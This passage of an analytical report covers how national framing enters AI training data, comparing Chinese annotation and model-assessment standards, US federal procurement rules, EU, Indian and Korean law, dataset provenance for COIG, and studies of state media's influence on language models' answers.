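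The standard presents this answer as functional annotation, which is supposed to be objective, but much of it is ordinary travel writing. An American annotator might be just as enthusiastic about Washington. The answer treats the city as a symbol of the nation as well as a place to visit, and includes nothing unfavourable about either one. It mentions the "elegant gardens" of the Old Summer Palace but not that British and French troops burned the palace in 1860. That omission hardly serves a Chinese national narrative, in which the destruction is a well-known grievance. The writer was probably just being cheerful, and a coder should be careful not to read a political purpose into every omission.

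The sample is also the preferred answer in a preference-training pair. In the 2024 draft, the rejected answer was a short, fairly plain statement that Beijing is the capital, one of the country's most important cities and worth a visit. A model trained on many such pairs might learn to prefer longer, more celebratory answers about China. In the final version, the rejected answer advises the user to go to Nanjing instead, with a note that this is not useful. The new pair more clearly contrasts a helpful answer with an unhelpful one. The celebratory answer is still the preferred one, although the appendix containing it is only informative.

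The final version also has a good example of how to state a legal fact. When a user wants to download pirated software, the preferred answer explains that this is illegal "in the People's Republic of China" and names the country's copyright law, so the user doesn't have to assume which country's law applies.

Safety demonstrations may have more influence on how a model presents China. The annotation standard recommends that they make up at least 3% of the annotated data, down from 30% of fine-tuning data in the draft. It also recommends at least 200 for each risk. Under the standard, annotators should write "positively guiding" answers to prompts that touch on a risk. A company that follows this advice will have about 200 demonstrations on national security, national interests and the national image, nearly all of which will probably show China favourably or redirect the conversation.

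The recommendations of 200 demonstrations per risk and a 3% share of the dataset are compatible only when the dataset is large. The 31 risks require 6,200 demonstrations if none counts toward more than one risk. That is 3% of about 207,000 items but 41% of 15,000, so a developer who includes 200 per risk in a small dataset will give these answers far more weight than the recommended 3%.

### Questions a Chinese service must be able to answer

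The service standard discourages companies from making their models refuse sensitive subjects by using two banks of at least 500 test questions each.

One bank contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination. One of these risks is harm to the national image. The assessor picks at least 300 questions from the bank, and the model has to refuse 95% of them.

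The other bank contains questions that the model should not refuse. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Each of these 13 topics needs at least 20 questions. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample, or 15 out of 300.

This second test counts refusals and does not grade the answers. A separate bank of at least 2,000 questions tests the answers for all 31 risks. These are the 29 that apply to training sources, plus two about inaccurate and unhelpful content in services with higher safety requirements. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every risk. A service therefore needs acceptable answers about Chinese history and the political system, and demonstrations are an obvious source of them.

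A company building a model for a specialised field can leave irrelevant topics out of the bank of questions the model should answer, but it must then add them to the bank of questions the model should refuse. For example, a medical chatbot does not have to answer questions about the martyrs, but it must reliably refuse them.

All the banks must cover every language that the service supports, so a Chinese company whose model also answers in English must have those answers tested too. This should make the model's answers more consistent across languages, and someone who compares only its Chinese and English answers could therefore mistake compliance for neutrality.

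For accuracy, the service standard refers to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is uncontroversial for perpetual motion machines, an example in the annotation standard, but the mainstream view of a disputed border's history differs between Beijing and Delhi. Chinese assessors will presumably apply the Chinese view.

### What the United States government requires when it buys a model

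The American rules start with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It applies only to federal purchasing, so a company that sells nothing to the federal government can ignore it. In the order, the White House says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas.

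The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04, explains how to apply two principles to the language models that agencies buy.

*Truth-seeking* means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

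*Ideological neutrality* means that a model should be a nonpartisan tool. Its developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The requirement to acknowledge contradictory information could improve answers to questions about disputed inventions or territories. The neutrality principle is less suited to national framing, because it concerns partisan and ideological judgments that a developer has made on purpose. An American default that both major parties share is not partisan and is usually unintentional. Telling a user in Germany that "an employer can dismiss an employee at any time without giving a reason" would not violate the neutrality principle. It might violate the truth-seeking principle, but only if someone noticed which country the user meant.

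Agencies have had to include the principles in new solicitations since 11 December 2025, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt, although the Office encourages agencies to apply the memorandum to them. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless the Office's director decides otherwise. The expiry clause does not apply to the executive order.

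Every vendor must supply basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, system or data. Users must also have a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical information such as model weights.

An agency that wants more assurance may request further information, and two of these optional requests bear directly on national framing. The agency may ask the developer to list any training or development done outside the United States, with the country and type of activity, and to report any changes it made to comply with regulation by a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government".

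A demonstration dataset written in Manila or Shanghai would probably fall under the first request. Knowing where a dataset was written helps to trace it but is a poor guide to its content, since annotators in Manila may have been following instructions from California. Taken literally, the second request covers changes made for California as well as those made for China or the European Union. The memorandum gives the agency information to consider in both cases and does not prohibit either activity.

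The memorandum also suggests tests that a vendor might report, such as paired prompts on political subjects. The Office adds that vendors will in some cases need to compare performance in several languages.

### How agencies have applied the American rules in 2026

On 8 May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a contract clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The clause addresses framing more directly than the memorandum does. The system may not "intentionally embed partisan framing in generic informational queries" unless the user explicitly requests a particular perspective. Its default answers also may not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint.

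The word "viewpoint" is broad enough to include Japan's position on the Senkaku Islands, so a model that adopted that position by default would arguably breach the clause. The vendor could not rely on good intentions alone, because the word "intentionally" applies only to partisan framing. The vendor could reply that the clause is about domestic politics, as its references to parties and nonpartisan service suggest.

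The contractor must test for bias, using paired and ambiguous prompts where feasible, and check once a year that the system still complies. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense. If the contractor doesn't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The contractor must also give notice of changes to training data sources that are likely to affect factuality or neutrality, as far as it knows of the changes and can disclose them.

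The clause does not include the optional requests about training abroad and foreign regulation. But elsewhere in the same letter, the department repeats that agencies must give priority to AI tools developed in America. For now, the letter excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, has been drafting its own clause. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". Many models would be hard to classify under this definition, since a company can train a model in Texas on demonstrations from Kenya.

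Ramsden and Loring (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, report that GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August. Most of the revision eased the burden on contractors, but the duty of neutrality became stricter. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft required only commercial efforts to ensure that a system complied with the two principles. Under the June draft, contractors would have to ensure compliance. That is a demanding promise when the model comes from another company, which may not know that it is supporting a federal contract.

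### The European Union's rules on data and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has no general rule that a chatbot's factual answers must be correct or neutral. Its strictest data rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or grading examinations. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, but a company that builds the same model into a recruitment tool may have to follow these rules.

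Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The developer must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Most national framing has no such effect; for example, whether the data calls the same islands "Senkaku" or "Diaoyu" would hardly matter in a recruitment tool.

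Article 10 also requires the data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose makes this necessary. A personnel tool for Germany whose demonstrations assume American dismissal law would have difficulty meeting this requirement, even if every demonstration were correct under that law. Of the rules discussed here, this is the closest to a ban on unstated national defaults, though it covers only a limited class of systems.

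The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment tools, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers should check the Act's current consolidated text before planning around these dates.

Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers name the main public datasets and list the top 10% of internet domains by volume of text collected. Small companies provide a shorter list of domains.

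This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The summary may show that a model's training text came largely from one country's websites, but it will not include individual demonstrations, and it may describe a private dataset written by contractors only in general terms.

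### Borders, maps and transparency in India and South Korea

India's Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1961 makes it a crime to publish a map of India that does not conform to the maps of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency. The penalty is up to six months in prison, a fine or both, and only the government can bring a complaint. The government's 2021 guidelines on geospatial data confirm that the agency's boundaries are the standard for political maps, and provide for free downloads of them.

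The provision applies to maps, so a model's drawing of the border carries more legal risk than a description in words. But the Act also makes it an offence to question India's territorial integrity or frontiers in speech or writing in a way likely to harm the country's safety or security. An attributed statement that China claims Arunachal Pradesh, a state in north-eastern India, should not ordinarily meet that condition. Indian newspapers regularly report the claim.

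South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, mainly requires transparency. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. For "high-impact" systems, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights, they must also be able to explain the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data, where technically feasible. The Act does not set an official version of history or geography, so a Korean model could call the islets Dokdo, or use both names, without breaching these duties.

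### Where the rules conflict

| Jurisdiction | What the rules regulate | Whose standard of accuracy applies | Whether they cover the framing of true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Data, answers and disclosure to the authorities | Chinese assessors, guided by "mainstream perception" | Yes, where it harms the national image or undermines national unity |
| United States (federal purchasing only) | Answers and disclosure to the buyer | The purchasing agency; the memorandum names no authority on facts | Yes, if partisan or ideological; national framing is uncertain |
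| European Union | Data for high-risk systems; public disclosure for general-purpose models | The system's purpose and the place where people use it | Only indirectly, through bias and unsuitable context |
| India (border law) | Published maps and some statements about frontiers | The Survey of India for maps | Yes, for borders |
| South Korea | Disclosure and labelling | None for ordinary factual answers | No |

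The clearest conflict concerns maps. China requires mapmakers to follow its official drawing of the national border. In August 2023 the Chinese government published a standard map that showed Arunachal Pradesh and Aksai Chin, a plateau that China controls and India claims, as Chinese territory. The Survey of India's maps show both areas as Indian, and India protested. No single border meets both countries' requirements, and a dashed line with a note about the dispute satisfies neither country. A developer has to use a different map for each country or leave the map out.

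China's content rules and the American purchasing rules conflict less directly, since they apply to different customers. Suppose a user asks whether Taiwan is part of China. Under the Energy Department's clause, the default answer must not favour a viewpoint, so a contractor would probably describe both governments' positions. A Chinese assessor might decide that giving them equal standing undermines national unity. The Chinese standard does not settle this, but few companies would want to risk failing the assessment. Companies could offer one version of the model in China and another to the American government.

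Separate versions of a model are harder to make if they share training data. A company can write new demonstrations for each country fairly cheaply, but text it removed from the shared pretraining data for China will also be missing from the American version. The company may have to disclose this removal, or a change made for the European Union, because either could count as a change made to comply with another government's regulation. An agency that receives such a disclosure still has to find out whether the change made the answers less accurate.

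Other differences are easier to accommodate. A developer can meet both China's requirement for a share of domestic data and the European requirement for data suited to the place of use, as long as it doesn't assume that one dataset will satisfy both. Mainland Chinese examples about labour contracts add nothing to a recruitment tool for Germany, and could make it worse if they don't name the country.

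## Tracing where the training text came from

A developer who wants to keep Chinese labour law out of a recruitment tool for Germany may not be able to identify every training example that relies on it just by reading the text. "An employee on probation can resign with three days' notice" is correct in China, while the usual notice period in Germany is two weeks. The sentence doesn't name a country, so the developer has to find out where it came from.

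National framing can reach a dataset by at least six routes.

| Route | How the framing gets in | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translated instructions | The translation keeps the original country's laws, holidays and examples | The text reads as if it were local |
| Annotators with national guidelines | Annotators follow one country's rules on names, borders and acceptable answers | Dataset descriptions often leave out the guidelines |
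| Examinations and textbooks | An examination board has already decided which answer is correct | The answer is correct under that syllabus |
| Answers from another model | The model supplies its own defaults | The dataset may not name the model |
| Models built on foreign open-weight models | A company retrains a foreign model that anyone can download, and some of its old answers survive | The new model has a local name and a local developer |
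| Government text on the web | Websites copy official wording and a crawler collects the copies | Most copies are on sites that don't belong to a government |

A single training example can involve work in several countries. An American model might generate a question, a Chinese team might translate it, and a Japanese company might train on the translation. Calling the data a "Chinese dataset" would describe only the translation step.

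### Inside the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist

COIG, the instruction collection on Academia Sinica's list of training text, combines most of these routes. Zhang and colleagues describe six parts.

| Part | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 67,798 | Three English-language collections, in Chinese translation |
| Examination questions | About 63,500 | Chinese school entrance, university entrance and civil service examinations |
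| Shared values | About 3,000 | 50 seed examples from Chinese ethics textbooks and examinations, which a model expanded |
| Regional values | 19,470 | Mainly web pages, specific to users in China |
| Corrective chats | 13,653 dialogues | A model's conversations based on CN-DBpedia, a Chinese knowledge base |
| Programming | 11,737 | Questions and solutions from the LeetCode website |

If each dialogue counts as one example, the examinations and the two sets on values make up about 86,000 of COIG's 179,000 examples, or 48%. This is an upper limit on the share of COIG that national examinations and values meaningfully shape, because a biology question is much the same in any country.

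For each examination question, annotators extracted the answer and its published analysis, and the team suggests using the analyses to train models in step-by-step reasoning. A model trained this way on a history question would learn the approved explanation as well as the approved conclusion.

The team intended the shared values for the whole Chinese-speaking world but took the seeds from Chinese textbooks, reasoning that these already reflect the common ground of different communities, such as China's 56 ethnic groups. Common ground within China may not extend to Taipei or Singapore, and any mismatch in a seed could carry over into the roughly 60 examples made from it. The two published samples, a headmaster's notice about the sports ground and a multiple-choice question about stress at work, are fairly harmless. The question treats optimism and time off as correct answers and complaining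 as a wrong one.

The team translated the general instructions with DeepL, a translation service. Annotators then decided whether each translation was usable, correcting 18,074 and rejecting fewer than 20. Some corrections fixed factual errors in the originals. None of the annotators' four labels covered answers that are true only in another country, so a fluent translation of a question about American taxes could pass. The team did see this problem with values. It decided against translating English datasets about them, partly because young adults in English-speaking countries often hear that they should move out, while many Chinese-speaking families are happy for them to stay.

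A dataset's own account of its origins can be wrong. Of the English source instructions for COIG, 66,007 come from Unnatural Instructions, whose creators used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to write it. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that no OpenAI system generated the source instructions. Anyone tracing American defaults in COIG would need to know that an OpenAI model was involved.

The same unnamed model wrote both parts of the corrective chats, in which a "student" makes mistakes and a "teacher" corrects them using an entry from the knowledge base. Whoever wrote the entry therefore decides what counts as a mistake, including when the topic is a historical event. In the published sample, about a hoverfly that preys on aphids, the reference text wrongly says that the fly damages cotton, and the teacher repeats this in the first and last rounds. The teacher could repeat a one-sided account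 of a war in the same way.

The team hired 223 Chinese college students to check the data and thanked volunteers from seven universities, all in mainland China, in its acknowledgements. They were well placed to catch bad Chinese but less likely to notice when the text treated mainland China as the default.

Parts of COIG have since been used in other datasets and models. *COIG-CQIA* describes a collection of 45,173 examples, including 101 from COIG's value sets and 3,000 from COIG-PC, as well as 5,542 examination questions and 1,706 examples from the state-published *Encyclopedia of China*. Its creators used GPT-4, an American model, to filter out low-quality and potentially harmful material before people reviewed the collection.

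They also trained Alibaba's Qwen2-7B model on each source separately. The model trained on the examples about human values ranked second of twelve by average score on a test of general tasks. The test covers tasks such as summarising, mathematics and programming, so it can't support the team's conclusion that this data kept models from leaning towards specific values. The high score does give other developers a reason to reuse the examples. *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023) had already added COIG's value examples to Bloom, a multilingual model, and compared its scores on general tasks and school subjects with and without them.

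### A provenance record for each source

A dataset builder can keep a record like the following for every source. The last two columns show the record for two parts of COIG, using details from Zhang and colleagues.

| Field | What to write | Examination questions | Corrective chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Address, version and download date | From the builder's own log | From the builder's own log |
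| Earlier sources | Every dataset, website or book behind the text | Websites, not listed | CN-DBpedia |
| First writer | Person, company or public body, with country | Chinese examination authorities | Writers of the reference entries, then a chat model |
| Intended readers | The people the text was for, with country | Pupils and job candidates in mainland China | Not stated |
| Changes of language | Original language, translator, any conversion of script | None reported | None reported |
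| Models | Name, version and base model of any model that wrote, translated or filtered the text | None reported | A chat model, not named |
| Rule for correct answers | The syllabus, guidelines or reference work | Published examination answers | The knowledge base |
| Checkers | Who they were and where they worked | Chinese college students | Chinese college students |
| Where the answer is correct | Country, or "anywhere" | Not recorded; probably mainland China for law and civics | Not recorded |
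| When the answer was correct | Date or period | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The original writer's country and the country where the answer is correct need separate fields because they can differ. A Chinese examiner can write a question about ancient Rome, and an American annotator can explain French inheritance law. If a source covers several countries, the dataset builder has to fill in both fields for each example.

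It also helps to mark every entry as documented, inferred or unknown. The unknown entries show which sources need a closer reading. The mistake about Unnatural Instructions shows why the builder should follow earlier sources back to the first writer where possible.

### Japanese models built on Qwen and DeepSeek

The field for a model's base matters because the developer's name can be misleading. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, identified 19 Japanese models that six companies had openly released by the end of July 2025, all built on Alibaba's Qwen or on models from DeepSeek. Qwen was attractive because it handled Japanese well and its licence allowed commercial use. Some of the 19 appear as "domestic base models" in projects organised by Japan's economy ministry and a national research body. A builder who uses one of them to write demonstrations might reasonably,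 but wrongly, record the answers as purely Japanese.

To find out what these models had inherited, Ito and Takaguchi took 300 questions from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to check compliance with China's rules. The questions concerned overthrowing the political system, harming national security or the national image, and splitting the country. The researchers asked 25 models these questions in simplified Chinese and searched the answers for phrases that signaled refusal, such as "sorry" or "cannot answer", or reservation, such as "as an AI language model".

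| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% |
| 4 Japanese models built on Qwen | 11.7% |
| 4 Western models, all from Meta's Llama series | 5.8% |

The Japanese models' average combines widely different scores. Two models scored 0%, one 11% and one 35.7%. The groups also overlap, since one Chinese model scored 0% and Llama 2 13B scored 21.3%.

Refusals alone are weak evidence of inheritance. A model from any country might decline to explain how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, which was one of the questions. The Japanese models' written answers are more revealing. One answered that question by calling the independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Another answered a question about Taiwan by citing the constitution of the People's Republic of China and calling Taiwan an inseparable part of China.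 Neither answer, at least in translation, contains any of the phrases the researchers counted. A model could therefore score 0% and still take Beijing's position throughout, although Ito and Takaguchi also read the answers and found much less of this in the two models with no refusals.

All four models had received further pretraining on Japanese text, so that pretraining alone does not explain why two of them changed more than the others. The researchers could not identify the cause. They also asked their questions only in Chinese, which may have encouraged mainland answers. A Japanese company should repeat the test in Japanese before deciding how much its customers would notice.

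### Government text on ordinary websites

The best-documented case is text that governments put on the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies that trace official Chinese wording from the web into training data and then test for its effects on models' answers.

They began with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, whichever outlet prints it. One had 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as following central government scripts. The other had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

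In their first study, the researchers compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open pretraining dataset drawn from web crawls. It contains about 189 million Chinese documents. They broke every text into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated how similar the two sets of sequences were. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the formula is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in text A × sequences in text B)

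Suppose an article has 100 sequences, a web page has 400, and they share 40. The similarity is 40 / √(100 × 400) = 0.2, the lowest score the researchers counted as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, and the other 94.8%. Most matches were partial overlaps, often on pages that combined several unrelated items.

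About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The share was much higher for political subjects, between 3.28% and 23.98% of documents that named leaders or institutions. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues note that only 0.04% of the documents came from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, which makes official text about 41 times as common. But this compares copies of official text anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. In a fairer comparison, the researchers looked for copied Wikipedia text in the same way and matched 0.13% of the documents. Official text was still about 12 times as common, which is a striking difference.

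Only 12.2% of the matches came from a known government or news site, though the true share is probably higher because the researchers' list of official sites is incomplete. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. A developer who blocks government domains will therefore probably leave most of the copied text in place. The list of top domains that the European Union requires would not reveal that text either.

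### What matching misses

A match shows that two texts share wording, but not which copied the other, since both may have used a third source. It also doesn't show whether the writer agreed with the words. An article that quotes a government script at length to criticise it would also match.

Matching five-word sequences misses almost all paraphrased text. Changing one word in the middle of a passage changes all five sequences that contain it. If an editor replaces every fifth word, the two versions still share 80% of their words but no five-word sequence, so their similarity is 0. Translation has the same effect, as does converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, unless the builder first puts both texts into the same script.

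Matching cannot detect omissions. If a thousand web pages leave out the same famine because of censorship, they share no copied sentence that would reveal the gap. To find such gaps, a builder needs a list of facts that the data should contain.

### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested indirectly what it contained. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each continuation with the real ending.

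They measured the difference by counting the character changes needed to turn one ending into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one. A result below 0.4 counted as memorised. By this measure, the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. A stricter limit of 0.2 roughly halved the rate.

The researchers checked how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX, and the official phrases had more varied endings than the others. This is evidence against the objection that official language is easy to guess because it is formulaic. The models had very probably seen this wording in training, but the test can't show which website or training stage it came from.

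### Adding official news to an open model

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed a model's training. They used Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three collections:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- documents from CulturaX without the official wording, matched by length.

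They saved each version after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then fine-tuned every version and the original model on the same 6,706 demonstrations, most of them in English. A model judge, GPT-4o, compared the answers to 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model answered Chinese-language questions more favourably to the Chinese government than the original did in almost 80% of comparisons, according to the judge. A rate of 50% would mean no difference. All three collections raised the rate, but scripted news raised it most. The researchers give an example of how far answers could move, taken after training on 64,000 examples.

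| Training added to Llama 2 | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| CulturaX documents | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

The comparison with other state-controlled news is the most informative, because both collections were in Chinese and covered similar subjects. The difference between them suggests that scripting has an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to Chinese in traditional characters and to Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. The main results held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

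The experiment probably overstates how much the same text would affect a commercial model. The official articles came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent material better. A commercial developer would normally mix such articles with far more text from other sources. The win rate also measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not by how much.

### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

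If official Chinese text influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They translated each pair of answers into the same language so that the nine human raters couldn't tell which question had been in Chinese, then asked the raters which answer was more positive.

For questions about China, the raters chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The second figure averages questions on which raters leaned in opposite directions, so language may still have made a difference for those countries.

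The same pattern appeared in a larger test judged by models. The judges preferred the answers to questions about China asked in Chinese in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The researchers had three people label a sample of the pairs, used the labels to correct for the judges' errors, and got similar results.

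Because questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask, the team used 822 questions from real ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites in the fifth study, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. In a separate sample of political requests to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a document for work. If people publish those texts, a later crawler may collect them as ordinary human writing.

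The language gap has other possible causes. Chinese authors may write more favourably about their own country without a government script, and censorship removes some of the criticism. In the Llama experiment, even the CulturaX documents without official wording made answers more favourable. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how much government scripts contribute.

### The pattern in other countries

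In their final study, Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries, excluding China, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. This made it more likely that a country's own media supplied much of the training text about its politics. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

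In countries with a less free press, answers in the country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, they were about as favourable or somewhat less so. The pattern appeared only for questions about the country itself, not for questions about the United States or China. It also held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English, and for three of the four models when they used Chinese instead.

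This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways, including how much text their languages have online. The researchers say that none of the six studies is decisive alone, and that state control of the media best explains them together. That seems reasonable, and the evidence is strongest for China, where they could trace the wording.

The researchers also tested a subject closer to ordinary factual questions, the vaccination schedules of more than 59 countries. The results suggested that public health authorities can influence models' answers too, especially in languages that few people speak outside the country. An institution may therefore be able to influence answers without propaganda, by publishing a lot of consistent text in its own language.

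### The 2026 replication and the stated limits

The original tests used models that are now old. The team has since used models current in 2026 to repeat the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English questions, and the cross-country study. It reports the results on a companion site, also called *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*.

The main findings held. Newer models completed far more of the memorised phrases, and still completed official phrases at least as often as those from general web text. Every model was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, press freedom had a correlation of −0.89 with how much more favourable answers were in the country's own language than in English, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The replication did not include the pretraining experiment, so the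 direct evidence of cause and effect still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages, so comparing its Chinese and English answers would reveal little of its slant.

Waight and colleagues name two main limits. Their collections capture only part of the government's direct influence on the media and almost none of its indirect influence, so the match rate of 1.64% is probably too low. They also could not observe a commercial model that had never trained on such text. They add that companies could remove the difference between languages, for instance by translating questions behind the scenes, without removing the influence on the model.

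### Using the method on demonstrations

All of this evidence concerns pretraining text, so it bears only indirectly on demonstrations. The researchers did not search any instruction set for official wording or train a model on slanted demonstrations. In their most relevant result, translating the 6,706 demonstrations into Chinese weakened the effect of the earlier pretraining for all three collections. The language of the demonstrations evidently matters, but the experiment doesn't show why.

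A builder can still use the matching method, with one change. Demonstrations are often short, and the similarity formula penalises a large difference in length. An answer of 30 words has 26 five-word sequences and an article of 1,000 words has 996. If the answer is copied word for word from the article, the similarity is only

26 / √(26 × 996) ≈ 0.16

which is below the 0.2 limit. It is better to calculate what share of the answer's sequences appears in the article, which here is 26 out of 26, or 100%. The builder can then enter the article as an earlier source in the provenance record and check whether the copied words are a plain fact, such as the date of a party congress, or one government's description of it.

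## Measuring slant across a whole dataset

Matching can show that one answer copies a government's wording, and a careful reader may notice framing in another. But to find out how common the problem is, a developer needs a random sample and a consistent way of counting.

### How many examples to read

If a proportion p of the examples have a problem, the chance of seeing at least one of them in a random sample of n is

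1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem affects a fraction p of the examples, the chance that a random sample of n examples includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing at least one affected example requires a sample of about 3,000 if the problem affects 0.1% of the dataset, or about 300 if it affects 1%.

This assumes that the reader recognises every case. A reader who notices only 80% of them would need to read about 3,700 examples to have the same chance of finding a problem that affects 0.1% of the dataset.

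Finding a problem takes fewer examples than measuring it. Three framed examples in a sample of 3,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.3%. Even if the reader finds none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%.

The sample has to be random, because many datasets are sorted by source and the first 3,000 records may all come from one website. Reservoir sampling draws a random sample in a single pass. The program keeps the first n records, then replaces a random record in the sample with the i-th record with probability n/i.

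For a known dispute, it is more efficient to search for every example that mentions it, under all its names and in every language, and read them all. A random sample of the rest then gives an estimate of how many framed examples the search missed. Suppose the search finds 200 examples in a dataset of 15,000, and 60 of them are framed. If 3 of 3,000 examples sampled from the remaining 14,800 are also framed, the remainder probably contains about 15 framed examples, for a total of about 75, or 0.5% of the dataset.

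### Counting the phrases each side prefers

Reading thousands of examples is slow, so political scientists often count words instead. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured the slant of 433 American daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of Congress. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called the federal tax on inheritances the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

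The economists chose such phrases with a chi-squared test, which compares how often each party used a phrase with how often it would have if both parties used it at the same rate. After discarding phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers, they kept the 1,000 that differed most between the parties on this test.

For each phrase they then fitted a straight line across the members of Congress, relating the phrase's share of a member's language (f) to George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's constituency. The line has an intercept a and a slope b, and a large positive slope means that members from Republican areas favour the phrase. A newspaper's slant is the value that best fits its own use of all 1,000 phrases:

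slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

The result estimates how Republican a constituency would be if its representative talked like the newspaper.

This measure is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with the ideology of their constituencies was 0.61. Squaring that gives 37%, so noise accounts for about 63% of the variation, and they assumed the same share for newspapers. They also had to drop the *Chicago Defender*, a historically Black newspaper, which was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of its score came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts liberal views in Congress but is ordinary vocabulary in a newspaper for Black readers.

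To measure national slant in the same way, a developer could replace the two parties with two governments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. But the articles differ in subject as well as framing. For instance, Russia's English-language outlets cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. Comparing all their articles would mostly turn up phrases that reveal the topic, so it is better to compare only articles about the same dispute.

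### A worked comparison of two place names

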